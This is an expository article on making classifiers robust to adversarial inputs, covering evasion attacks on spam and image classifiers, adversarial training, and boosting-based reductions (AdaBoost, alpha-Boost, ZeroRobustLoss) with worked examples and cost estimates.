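# Boosting a classifier's robustness with the counterexamples an attacker finds

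## What does an attacker's counterexample teach a classifier?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph. Developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on fresh examples from the same source. Classifiers that rarely err on ordinary inputs often fail on inputs that somebody has altered to get the wrong label, so a good test score is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle altered inputs. The obvious remedy is to collect the altered inputs, attach the correct labels and train again. Boosting, a technique from around 1990 for combining many mediocre classifiers into one good one, provides algorithms for doing this with proven guarantees, including a limit on how many rounds of collecting and retraining are needed.

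*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes how spammers disguise words that a filter associates with spam, or insert words that are common in legitimate mail. Suppose a filter catches an advertisement for "cheap pills". The sender changes the phrase to "cheap p1lls", adds a line about a project meeting, and the message gets through. Anyone who reads it still sees an advertisement, so the filter's owner can add it to the training data, correctly labeled as spam. The retrained filter will probably catch that message, but it is much less clear whether it will catch the sender's next rewrite.

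The same thing happens with images, where the alteration can be too small to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) takes a picture that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified correctly and shifts each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network's label changes from "panda" to "gibbon" in the paper's figure, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints.

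### The basic terms

The perturbation set of an example x, written U(x), contains all the inputs an attacker may substitute for x. For images, it is usually every picture whose pixels each differ from x's by at most some small amount. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words the sender may change, because a message with too many changes loses its meaning. A counterexample is an input in U(x) that the current classifier labels wrongly.

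The theory measures a classifier h by its robust risk. If examples x with correct labels y come from a distribution D, the robust risk is

$$R_U(h; D) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ has } h(z) \neq y\,\right].$$

Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, describes this as the probability of a mistake on a random example or on any perturbation of it. By this strict standard, a filter that correctly handles 999 of the 1,000 permitted versions of a message still fails on that message, because the sender can use the one it gets wrong. If U(x) contains only x, the formula reduces to the ordinary error rate.

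A toy spam filter scores each message and labels everything above a threshold as spam. In the data, all legitimate messages score below 4 and all spam scores above 6, and an attacker can move any score by up to 1. A threshold of 5.8 makes no mistakes on the data, but a spammer whose message scores 6.1 can lower it to 5.1 and get it through. That counterexample, a score of 5.1 with the label "spam", rules out every threshold from 5.1 upwards. No amount of ordinary mail could have ruled them all out, because no ordinary message scores between 4 and 6. The counterexample supplies a correct label where the data had none. But it supplies only one, and a learner that moved the threshold to 5.09 would still miss a spam message lowered from 6.05 to 5.05.

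A threshold of exactly 5 has zero robust risk here. Much of the theory assumes the realizable setting, in which some classifier in the class under consideration has zero robust risk. This assumption would fail if the attacker could move scores by 2, because a score of 5 might then come from a legitimate message or from spam, and no classifier could be right about both.

The labels also depend on the assumption that an altered input keeps its original label, since nobody relabels the altered images by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues compare their procedure to a learner that requests labels for new points, except that a rule copies labels from nearby points instead of a human providing them. If the perturbation set is too large, some of the copied labels are wrong and the loop trains the classifier on those errors.

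A learning algorithm PAC-learns ("probably approximately correct") a class of classifiers if, whenever some member of the class labels everything correctly, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a classifier whose error is at most ε. The number of random examples it needs may depend on ε and δ, but not on the distribution the examples come from. Robust PAC learning replaces error with robust risk in this definition.

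How many examples that takes depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A single point can receive either label, depending on which side of the threshold it lies, but no threshold can label the lower of two points spam and the higher one legitimate. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

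A base learner is an existing learning algorithm that a larger scheme calls repeatedly without using its internal details. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020) motivate this approach by noting that many working systems use ordinary learning methods with no guarantee of robustness, and that a wrapper that only calls the existing learner would spare their owners from rebuilding the learner.

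The attacker here acts at test time, after training has finished, and can change only the inputs. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem, and a training loop that assumes its labels are correct does not address it. During training, the developer normally runs a search program in the attacker's place. Some theorems assume a perfect attack oracle, a search that finds a counterexample whenever one exists, but real search programs are not guaranteed to do so.

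### Retraining, voting and dividing up the inputs

The simplest use of counterexamples is to train a single model on them. For neural networks this is adversarial training. The developer takes a batch of examples, runs an attack on the current network to find a damaging version of each one, performs an ordinary training step on the altered inputs with the original labels, and then repeats all of this with the network that results. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as one formula:

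$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

θ is the network's parameters, S is the set of permitted changes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The attack searches for the inner maximum, and training searches for the outer minimum. Goodfellow's team approximated the inner maximum in a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller such steps and brings the result back into the permitted set after each one.

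Training on an attacker's counterexamples makes a classifier more robust, but only partly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network without adversarial training got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, and that training on a constantly refreshed supply of them cut this to 17.9 percent. They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and those networks still got 86.2 and 90.4 percent of the attacked images wrong, depending on the kind of noise. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the attacker's changes, since seeing slightly altered digits did almost nothing by itself. However, the 17.9 percent applies only to the one-step attack, and a more thorough search could find more errors. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 kept an accuracy of 89 percent on MNIST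 and 46 percent on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, against a suite of stronger attacks.

Adversarial training resembles boosting in that both direct the learner towards its own mistakes. But adversarial training overwrites the network at every step and uses the latest version as the final classifier, and nothing in the procedure prevents the repair of one counterexample from reopening an older one. A boosting algorithm keeps the classifier from each round and has a guarantee for their combination, which holds if the base learner meets a requirement specified in advance for each round. Adversarial training has no comparable requirement that would guarantee its result. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, wrote that nobody had a formal guarantee that an adversarially trained classifier would withstand attacks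 on new examples, even attacks by the same program that supplied the training inputs.

Boosting in the strict sense reweights the data and combines several models by vote. The core of Montasser and colleagues' 2020 method replaces each training example with every member of its perturbation set, all with the original label. A boosting algorithm then runs the base learner on a sample from this enlarged set, reduces the weight of the points that the new classifier gets right, and repeats. Inputs that the classifiers keep getting wrong take up a growing share of the weight. The final classifier outputs the majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds.

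A majority vote can be robust even if the individual classifiers are not. Suppose a message has three permitted versions, and each of three classifiers mislabels a different one. An attacker can fool any single classifier but not the majority vote, because every version gets two correct votes out of three. Retraining a single model can't provide this benefit, because there is only ever one classifier to vote.

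Voting fails when too few of the classifiers are reliable on a given example. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) consider base learners that produce classifiers accurate on ordinary inputs but resistant to attack on only a small share of them, say 10 percent. If ten such classifiers each resist attack on a different tenth of the data, an attacker may be able to change nine of the ten votes on any particular example. Blum and colleagues instead arrange the classifiers in a cascade. A classifier answers on an input z only if it gives the same label to every ordinary example that an attacker could have turned into z; otherwise it abstains, and z passes to the next classifier. Each new classifier trains on examples for which an attacker can still make all the earlier ones abstain. A vote is enough if the base learner is already robust on more than half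 of the examples, however the data are weighted.

### Where the idea came from

Learning theorists studied counterexamples long before anyone attacked a neural network. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) analysed a learner that proposes a complete rule to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns an input on which the rule is wrong. In one of Angluin's examples, the learner has to work out when one poker hand beats another. It proposes that the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value, and the teacher replies with a pair of twos, which loses to a pair of jacks.

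Angluin's analysis also shows that how much a counterexample teaches depends on how the learner chose the classifier it refutes. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules. A learner that proposes them one at a time may eliminate only one with each counterexample and need 1,023 proposals. A learner that proposes the majority vote of all the surviving candidates needs at most 10, because a counterexample to the vote is an input on which at least half of the survivors were wrong, and all of those are eliminated. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the survivors is impractical for most classes, but the calculation explains why votes are used so often in this subject.

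In December 1988, in a class project titled *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, Kearns (1988) took up a question that Kearns and Leslie Valiant had raised, whether an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing can always be turned into one that is as accurate as desired. Kearns showed that running the weak algorithm many times on the same data and taking a vote is not enough. In the counterexample, four kinds of positive example make up 51, 24, 24 and 1 percent of the positive data, and the weak algorithm stops as soon as it gets just over half of the positive examples right. Nearly every run stops without having learned anything from the rarest kind, so the vote gets that 1 percent wrong however many runs take part. Kearns proposed training each new classifier on the failures of its predecessors instead, but had no proof that this would work.

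*The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proves that a scheme of this type can reduce error. The scheme trains one classifier on the original data, a second on data filtered so that the first is right only half the time, and a third on examples where the first two disagree. It then takes their majority vote. If each classifier errs on at most 40 percent of its own data, the vote errs on at most 35.2 percent of the original data. Applying the construction recursively makes the error as small as desired.

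Work on attacks developed separately. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces doubts about the security of machine learning back to 2004, when papers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made an image network label quite different pictures "ostrich" by changing them in ways a viewer could hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

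Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of counterexamples into the training of a small digit classifier and brought its test error below 1.2 percent, against 1.6 percent for a comparable network trained without the pool. They measured that error on ordinary digits, so it isn't evidence that the classifier resisted attack. They compared the method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding the training images a model gets wrong and emphasizing them in the next round. Boosting does something similar with its weights. Networks are still vulnerable to small perturbations, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

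The two lines of work came together mainly between 2019 and 2022, although a few papers from 2015 onwards had given robust learning schemes whose resource requirements grew faster than the number of permitted perturbations. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that any class with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly if the learner may output something outside the class, such as a majority vote of its members. Their algorithm needed a robust empirical risk minimizer, a demanding subroutine that returns the classifier in the class with the fewest training examples open to attack. The 2020 paper replaced this subroutine with calls to an ordinary base learner. It also showed that a learner need not know the perturbation set in advance if it has a perfect attack oracle and a base learner that updates after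 each example. In the 2021 paper, the same three researchers proved that the number of oracle calls in this setting must grow with the Littlestone dimension, the smallest number of mistakes that any learner that updates after each example can guarantee. They also extended the approach to imperfect attackers, and the cascade followed in 2022.

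## Why does boosting need so few rounds?

The robust learning schemes of 2019 to 2022 are built on a boosting algorithm, so the number of boosting rounds largely determines how often they call the base learner. Boosting needs few rounds because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of training points. If the points each classifier gets wrong carry at most a third of the total weight, 125 rounds are enough to label 1,000 training points correctly, and 249 are enough for a million.

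That condition is the weak-learning assumption. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (Høgsgaard, 2026) states it for a fixed training set: however the weight is spread over the points, the base learner returns a classifier whose weighted error is at most ½ − γ, for some fixed γ above zero. Such a base learner is called a weak learner, and γ is its edge. An error of one third means an edge of 1/6. Guessing already achieves an error of ½, so the base learner only has to do slightly better, but it must do so for every possible weighting. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of the data has a weighted error of 1 when all the weight is on the other 10 percent, so the base learner must then return a different one.

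### AdaBoost and α-Boost

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, uses the labels −1 and +1. It starts with equal weights, D₁(i) = 1/n for each of the n points, and then repeats four steps in each round t:

1. Call the weak learner with the weights D_t and receive a classifier h_t.
2. Add up the weights of the points that h_t gets wrong. The sum is the weighted error ε_t.
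3. Give h_t the vote weight α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t).
4. Multiply a point's weight by e^(−α_t) if h_t labels it correctly and by e^(α_t) if not, then divide every weight by the new total, Z_t, so that the weights add up to 1 again.

After T rounds, the final classifier adds up the weighted votes, f(x) = α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x), and outputs the sign of the sum. A classifier with error 1/10 gets a weight of 1.10, one with error 1/3 gets 0.35, and one that does no better than chance gets zero.

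Freund and Schapire (1997) point out in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* that after AdaBoost updates the weights, the latest classifier's error on them is exactly ½, no better than chance. A weak learner therefore can't return the same classifier twice in a row and has to find one that makes different mistakes. Freund's earlier algorithm, boost-by-majority, needed to know the edge in advance, whereas AdaBoost measures the error in each round and adjusts.

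α-Boost is simpler. It uses one fixed α in every round and gives each classifier one vote. In the version that Montasser and colleagues use, the algorithm draws a sample of fixed size according to the current weights, trains the base learner on it, and tries again if the weighted error exceeds 1/3. It then multiplies the weight of each correctly labelled point by e^(−2α), leaves the other weights alone and rescales. The rescaling makes this the same update as AdaBoost's with a constant α. Drawing a sample also means that the base learner needs no way of handling weights, because it only ever receives an ordinary list of examples.

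### The proof

Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, gives a short proof of AdaBoost's bound that tracks the totals Z_t. Each update multiplies the weight of point i by e^(−α_t y_i h_t(x_i)) and divides it by Z_t. After T rounds the weight is therefore

$$D_{T+1}(i)=\frac{e^{-y_i f(x_i)}}{n\,Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_T}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_i f(x_i)} = Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_T.$$

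If the vote gets point i wrong, then f(x_i) is zero or has the opposite sign to y_i, and e^(−y_i f(x_i)) is at least 1. The left-hand side is therefore at least as large as the share of points that the vote gets wrong, and it only remains to show that the product on the right is small. In round t, the correctly labelled points hold weight 1 − ε_t and the others hold ε_t. With γ_t = ½ − ε_t,

$$Z_t=(1-\varepsilon_t)e^{-\alpha_t}+\varepsilon_t e^{\alpha_t}=2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}=\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2}\le e^{-2\gamma_t^2}.$$

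AdaBoost's formula for α_t is the choice that makes Z_t as small as possible. Multiplying over the rounds gives

$$\text{share of points wrong}\;\le\; e^{-2(\gamma_1^2+\dots+\gamma_T^2)}\;\le\; e^{-2\gamma^2 T}.$$

The share of the n points that are misclassified is always a multiple of 1/n. Once the bound drops below 1/n, the share must be zero. This happens when the number of rounds T exceeds ln(n)/(2γ²), which for γ = 1/6 means more than 18 ln n rounds.

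Without the rescaling, the total weight starts at n, and each round multiplies it by at most 0.943 when the error is at most 1/3. Any point that the final vote gets wrong still has a weight of at least 1. After enough rounds the total weight falls below 1, so the final vote can't get any point wrong. Angluin's majority-vote learner needed few proposals for a similar reason.

The number of rounds grows with 1/γ², however, so a weak learner with a small edge needs many more. For 1,000 points, a weak learner with 49 percent error needs about 34,500 rounds, while one with an error of 1/3 needs 125. A developer who can tolerate a few errors can stop earlier. With an error of 1/3, getting 99 percent of the points right takes 83 rounds, however many points there are.

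Freund and Schapire note that the bound has the same form as a classic result about coin flips. If T classifiers erred independently, each with probability ½ − γ on any given point, the chance of a wrong majority would also be at most e^(−2γ²T). Classifiers trained on the same data don't err independently, which is why voting alone failed in Kearns's example. With reweighting, the vote achieves the same bound without assuming independence.

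### Six points by hand

Suppose a training set has six points, and the weak learner can choose among three classifiers. The first is wrong on points 1 and 2, the second on points 3 and 4, and the third on points 5 and 6. AdaBoost receives them in that order.

The weights are easy to compute by hand because each update brings the latest classifier's weighted error to ½, so the points it got wrong hold half of the total weight and the points it got right hold the other half.

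| | Weight of points 1 and 2 (each) | Weight of points 3 and 4 (each) | Weight of points 5 and 6 (each) | Classifier wrong on | Weighted error | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 | ½ ln 2 = 0.347 |
| Round 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 and 4 | 1/4 | ½ ln 3 = 0.549 |
| Round 3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 5 and 6 | 1/6 | ½ ln 5 = 0.805 |
| After round 3 | 1/10 | 3/20 | 1/4 | | | |

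On points 1 and 2, the second and third classifiers outvote the first by 0.549 + 0.805 − 0.347 = 1.01. The correct label wins by 0.60 on points 3 and 4, and by only 0.09 on points 5 and 6. The vote is right on all six points, although each classifier misclassifies two of them.

The bound is much more conservative. The product of the three totals Z_t is 0.61, which would still allow three errors among six points, and the general formula with γ = 1/6 gives 33 rounds. The bound has to hold for the least helpful weak learner that meets the assumption, whereas this one happened to make its mistakes on a new pair of points each time.

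### Why a bare majority is not enough

On points 5 and 6, the correct label gets just 52.7 percent of AdaBoost's vote weight. That is enough to label the training points correctly, but the robust learning schemes need a larger majority because they later discard most of the voters.

α-Boost can provide it, and the bookkeeping argument shows how. Give each of the n points a starting weight of 1, and suppose each classifier is right on at least 2/3 of the current weight. One round then multiplies the total by at most 1 − ⅔(1 − e^(−2α)). If a share s of the T classifiers is right on some point, that point ends with weight e^(−2αsT), which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and simplifying gives the bound that Blum and colleagues use:

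$$s\;\ge\;\frac23-\frac{2\alpha}{3}-\frac{\ln n}{2\alpha T}.$$

A large step α reduces accuracy through the first subtracted term, but making it small requires more rounds to shrink the second. With α = 1/8, Blum and colleagues show that a strict majority of voters is right on every point after 1 + 48 ln n rounds. With α = 1/12 and 112 ln n rounds, the right-hand side is 0.557, a little above 5/9. Montasser and colleagues use a slightly different step to state this stronger guarantee, that at least 5/9 of the voters are right on every point after 112 ln n rounds, rounded up. For 1,000 points, this is 774 rounds.

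The lead of 5/9 over ½ is 1/18. Montasser and colleagues then draw a small random subset of the voters, using a lemma of Moran and Yehudayoff from 2016. If the subset is large enough, the share of correct voters changes by less than 1/18 on every input at once, so it stays above 5/9 − 1/18 = ½ on the training points and the smaller vote is still right on all of them. The number of voters required depends on the dual VC dimension of the class, not on the number of training points. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of classifiers in the class that can together produce every possible pattern of outputs as the input varies. The number of voters also grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a lead of 1/100 would require about 30 times as many as a lead of 1/18. Using few voters matters because proofs about new examples depend on the vote being simple, and a vote among a few classifiers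 is simpler than one among hundreds.

If AdaBoost keeps running, the correct votes also build up a lead over the wrong ones. Høgsgaard shows that after ln(n)/γ² rounds, twice the number needed to remove all errors, the correct votes outweigh the wrong ones by more than γ/2 of the total weight on every point. For an edge of 1/6, more than 54 percent of the vote weight is then on the correct side.

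### Boosting as a game

The proof shows that the loop works but gives little idea why classifiers that each do well on one weighting should combine into a vote that is right everywhere. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain this with a game between two players. The first picks a data point and the second picks a classifier. The first player wins 1 if the classifier gets the point wrong and 0 otherwise. A table with a row for each classifier and a column for each point records the outcomes. Either player may choose at random. The first player's probabilities are then a weighting of the data, and the second's are the weights in a vote among the classifiers.

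The weak-learning assumption describes what happens when the points player has to reveal the weighting first: the other player can always answer with a classifier whose error is at most ½ − γ. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a zero-sum game like this one, moving second brings no advantage if both players can randomize:

$$\max_{\text{weightings}}\;\min_{\text{classifiers}}\;\text{error}\;=\;\min_{\text{mixtures}}\;\max_{\text{points}}\;\text{error}.$$

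If the left side is at most ½ − γ, so is the right side. So there is one fixed mixture of classifiers in which, for every point, the classifiers that get it wrong hold at most ½ − γ of the weight. That is less than half, so the weighted majority vote is correct on every point.

In the six-point example, both sides of the equation equal 1/3. Under any weighting, at least one of the three pairs has at most a third of the weight, so the classifier that gets that pair wrong has an error of 1/3 or less. When all points have equal weight, no classifier does better than 1/3. If each classifier gets one third of the vote, exactly one third of the vote is wrong on each point. The edge is therefore 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

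The theorem proves that such a vote exists but does not give a way to find it. Hsu (2020) notes in *Boosting* that linear programming could find it given a list of every classifier in the class, but most classes are far too large to list. Boosting needs no such list. The booster acts as the points player and shifts weight towards the points that earlier classifiers got wrong, and the weak learner replies with one classifier per round. Roeder (2019) shows in *COS 511*, the notes of a lecture by Schapire, that after T rounds the share of classifiers that are right on any point is at least ½ + γ minus a term of order √(ln(n)/T). The simple algorithm that Freund and Schapire derived from the game in 1996 takes 4 ln(n)/γ² rounds to make this share a majority. AdaBoost chooses its step more carefully and needs only an eighth as many rounds.

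### The weights as an attacker

The vote can be made robust by playing the same game on the enlarged training set, which has every permitted input as a point. The points player now acts as an attacker, choosing an example and a permitted alteration of it. A weighting is a randomized attack, and a weak learner is one that can beat any randomized attack by a fixed amount once it knows the probabilities. The minimax theorem then guarantees a vote that leaves no counterexample to any training example. The round bound still holds with n|U| in place of n, where |U| is the largest number of inputs in any perturbation set.

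This attacker takes all the classifiers so far into account, whereas the one in adversarial training looks for the input that does most damage to the latest network. In AdaBoost, an input's weight is proportional to e^(−y f(x)), where f is the combined vote of all the classifiers so far. An input that the latest classifier gets right can still have a large weight if several earlier ones got it wrong. If a later classifier fails on an input that an earlier one handled, the input's weight rises again.

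Blum and colleagues describe another version that keeps one weight per original example. α-Boost lowers that weight only if the latest classifier is right on every input in the example's perturbation set. The number of rounds then depends only on n, but the base learner has a much harder task, because each classifier it returns must withstand attack on examples that carry two thirds of the weight.

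### When the weak learner has no edge

If a classifier has an error of exactly ½, its vote weight is zero and the update changes nothing, so AdaBoost stalls. More often, the edge shrinks gradually. Freund and Schapire expected errors to rise in practice as the weights move away from the original data. Their bound allows for this because it uses the error measured in each round, so a developer can compute it during training and see whether it is still falling.

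When the edge disappears, the problem may be one that no booster could solve, regardless of the number of rounds or the step size. Hsu shows that the weak-learning assumption holds with a given edge exactly when some weighted vote has a corresponding lead on every point. If there is a weighting on which every classifier in the class has an error of at least ½, then every weighted vote of those classifiers fails to give the correct side a majority on at least one point.

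The simplest cause is a class that is too limited. Suppose the threshold spam filter's data contain a spam message with score 3 and a legitimate one with score 7, each with half of the weight. A threshold below 3 gets the legitimate message wrong, a threshold above 7 gets the spam wrong, and one in between gets both wrong. So every threshold has a weighted error of at least ½. A vote among such filters can't help, because raising the score can only add votes for "spam". Fixing this requires a richer class, such as rules that also use the sender. The richest class isn't necessarily best, though, since a class that can fit anything can also fit errors in the data.

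Perturbed inputs can cause a failure that doesn't depend on the hypothesis class. If the attacker can move the filter's scores by 2, the enlarged training set may contain two copies of a message with score 5, with opposite labels. If each copy has half of the weight, any classifier has an error of ½.

AdaBoost finds this weighting by itself. Each classifier is right on one copy and wrong on the other, so before rescaling, the update multiplies one copy's weight by e^(α_t) and the other's by e^(−α_t). The product of the two weights stays constant, and their sum never falls below its starting value. The other weights can shrink, so the pair makes up a growing share of the total until the edge is gone. With n points in the enlarged set, the product of the totals Z_t can't fall below 2/n, so the squared edges across all rounds sum to at most ½ ln(n/2). For 1,000 points, a weak learner could keep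 an edge of 1/6 for at most 111 rounds.

The realizable setting rules out both problems. If some classifier in the class is right on every permitted input, it is also right under every weighting of the enlarged set. An algorithm that PAC-learns the class will then reach an error of 1/3 on any such weighting, given a large enough sample, so α-Boost can safely keep trying until the base learner reaches that error. Without the realizability assumption, a base learner that is very accurate on ordinary data may still do no better than chance on attacked inputs.

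Mislabelled data cause trouble for boosting even if a good classifier exists. Suppose someone has marked one legitimate message as spam, and every classifier has a weighted error of 1/3 and labels the message as legitimate. Each round doubles the message's weight relative to the points that the classifier gets right, so after ten rounds the message has 1,024 times the weight of a point that all ten classifiers got right. The weak learner must then fit the wrong label or lose its edge over random guessing. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) examines a data set that Long and Servedio devised in 2008, with four points, two of them identical. A rule that reads only the first coordinate labels all four correctly, so if a booster fails after someone corrupts the labels, the cause is not a lack of suitable classifiers.

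Some boosters limit the damage from bad data by giving up on points they keep getting wrong. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), where "robust" refers to tolerance of such data and not to attacks, builds on boost-by-majority, which gives little weight in its later rounds to points that are still badly misclassified. This is risky in a counterexample loop, because an input that stays wrong round after round may have a bad label or may reveal a real weakness that the classifiers have yet to repair, and the weights alone can't distinguish the two. If the label was right, giving up on the input leaves it for the attacker to use.

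## Can any learning algorithm be made robust this way?

In principle, any algorithm can be made robust this way if it PAC-learns a class that contains a robust classifier. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that boosting such an algorithm on the enlarged training set produces a robust classifier, and that the number of calls to the algorithm grows only with the logarithm of |U|, the largest number of inputs in any perturbation set. A developer could run the method for a spam filter with a million permitted versions of each message, but the usual perturbation sets for images are too large for anyone to run it as written.

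The result is a reduction, meaning that it solves robust learning by calling an algorithm for ordinary learning. It takes that learning algorithm as input, rather than a finished classifier. Montasser and colleagues contrast it with a 2020 method by Salman and others that takes a finished classifier and returns, for each input, a label and a distance within which that label can't change. The label may still be wrong, and the distance may be shorter than the attacker's reach. The reduction has to retrain many times, but it guarantees a small robust risk.

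### Removing every counterexample from the training set

The core of the algorithm is a procedure called ZeroRobustLoss. It takes a set of labelled examples and a base learner, and works in three steps:

1. Replace each example with every input in its perturbation set, all with the original label.
2. Run α-Boost on this list, calling the base learner again whenever a classifier's weighted error exceeds 1/3.
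3. Pick some of the classifiers at random and take their majority vote. If the vote gets any input on the list wrong, pick again.

If the vote is correct on the whole list, none of the examples has a counterexample. The random selection can succeed because α-Boost ensures that at least 5/9 of the vote is correct on every listed input. The base learner always receives ordinary labelled examples and needs no indication that some are altered.

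Suppose the threshold spam filter's training set has two legitimate messages, with scores 1.0 and 3.9, and two spam messages, with scores 6.1 and 9.0. The attacker can move a score by up to 1 in steps of 0.1, so each message has 21 versions and the list has 84 inputs. The base learner returns a threshold of 5.8, which classifies all four original messages correctly but misclassifies the eight versions of the 6.1 message that score from 5.1 to 5.8. These are less than 10 percent of the list, so α-Boost accepts the threshold.

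α-Boost then cuts the weight of the other 76 inputs by about 12 percent. If the base learner kept returning 5.8, the eight inputs would hold more than a third of the weight after 13 rounds, and α-Boost would reject the threshold in the fourteenth. The base learner would then have to return a threshold that catches at least some of the lowered spam.

### Where the square comes from

For m training examples and a permitted failure probability δ, the full algorithm calls the base learner

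$$O\!\left((\log m+\log|U|)^2+\log(1/\delta)\right)$$

times. The list has at most m|U| inputs, and boosting needs a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which is log m + log|U|. One run of ZeroRobustLoss on the whole training set would therefore be enough to protect the training examples.

The square arises because the full algorithm runs one boosting procedure inside another. Montasser and colleagues need the outer run for their guarantee on new examples. Each of its rounds calls ZeroRobustLoss, itself a complete boosting run, on a small part of the training set. Both runs take on the order of log m + log|U| rounds, and the two numbers multiply.

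The log(1/δ) term allows for an unusually long series of failed calls to the learner. A PAC learner can fail when its sample is unrepresentative, and the proof assumes only that each call succeeds with some constant probability, such as 2/3. At that rate, a round takes 1.5 attempts on average.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaces the outer boosting run with bagging, which trains on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote among the resulting classifiers. The number of resamples depends on the dual VC dimension and not on |U|. Montasser notes that earlier reductions, including the one from 2020, build a robust empirical risk minimizer, so they can use bagging directly. If ZeroRobustLoss handles each resample, the total number of calls grows with log|U| instead of its square.

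Bagging also allows the resamples to run in parallel, because none depends on the others. The rounds inside ZeroRobustLoss still have to run in order, since each weighting depends on the previous classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently found a similar bagging scheme in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. They cite Karbasi and Larsen, who showed in 2024 that, for boosting in general, greatly reducing the number of sequential rounds can require exponentially more calls to the weak learner.

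### What the bound means for spam and for images

With 1,000 training messages and a million permitted versions of each, the list has a billion entries. The bound of 18 ln n for a single boosting run gives about 374 rounds. The base learner's task doesn't get harder as the list grows, because its sample size depends on the VC and dual VC dimensions, not on |U|. Most of the computation goes into updating the weights, which requires checking each new classifier against the whole list. At a million messages per second, each check takes about 17 minutes and all 374 take a little over four days, which is slow but feasible.

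The CIFAR10 training set has 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If the attacker may move each value up or down by as many as 8 levels out of 256, there are up to 17 options per value and 17^3072 versions of each image, a number with 3,780 digits. Its natural logarithm, ln|U|, is only about 8,700, and the bound for one boosting run is about 157,000 rounds.

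The rounds can't run in parallel, so if training a network took only a minute, 157,000 rounds would take 109 days. But ZeroRobustLoss needs the 5/9 majority, which takes 112 ln n rounds, or about 976,000. An outer boosting run of the same length brings the total to roughly 950 billion calls.

Weakening the attacker barely lowers the bound on the number of rounds. Even if each value may move by only one level, the 18 ln n bound is about 61,000 rounds, because ln|U| is proportional to the number of values in the image and depends only weakly on how far each may move. Improving the base learner lowers the bound more. If its weighted error is 10 percent in every round instead of a third, AdaBoost's bound falls from 157,000 rounds to about 27,000. These are worst-case figures, and a real run might finish much earlier, as the six-point example did.

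But the size of the list is a worse problem than the number of rounds. No computer can store weights for 17^3072 versions of an image, or check that a vote is correct on all of them. A practical method has to use a small subset of the perturbations, so its guarantee depends on how it chooses them.

### Drawing perturbations without listing them

α-Boost doesn't need to store the weights. Before rescaling, the weight of an input is e^(−2αk), where k is the number of classifiers so far that label it correctly, so a program that has kept the classifiers can compute the weight of any input when it needs it. What the booster needs is a way to draw inputs in proportion to these weights.

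Montasser and colleagues define a sampling oracle that would provide this. It takes an example x and a function E that assigns a number to every input. It draws an input z from U(x) with probability proportional to e^(E(z)), and calculates the probability that z would fall in U(x) if it were drawn from all inputs with the same weighting. For an example with label y, the booster sets E(z) to −2α times the number of classifiers that output y on z. It then picks an original example according to the combined weight of that example's perturbations, and uses the oracle to draw one of them.

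Such an oracle is easy to build for the threshold filter. A hundred thresholds divide the range of scores an attacker can reach into at most 101 stretches, and the same classifiers are right throughout each stretch. A program can calculate each stretch's weight, pick a stretch according to its weight and draw a score from it. This takes the same amount of work whether the range contains 21 possible scores or a billion.

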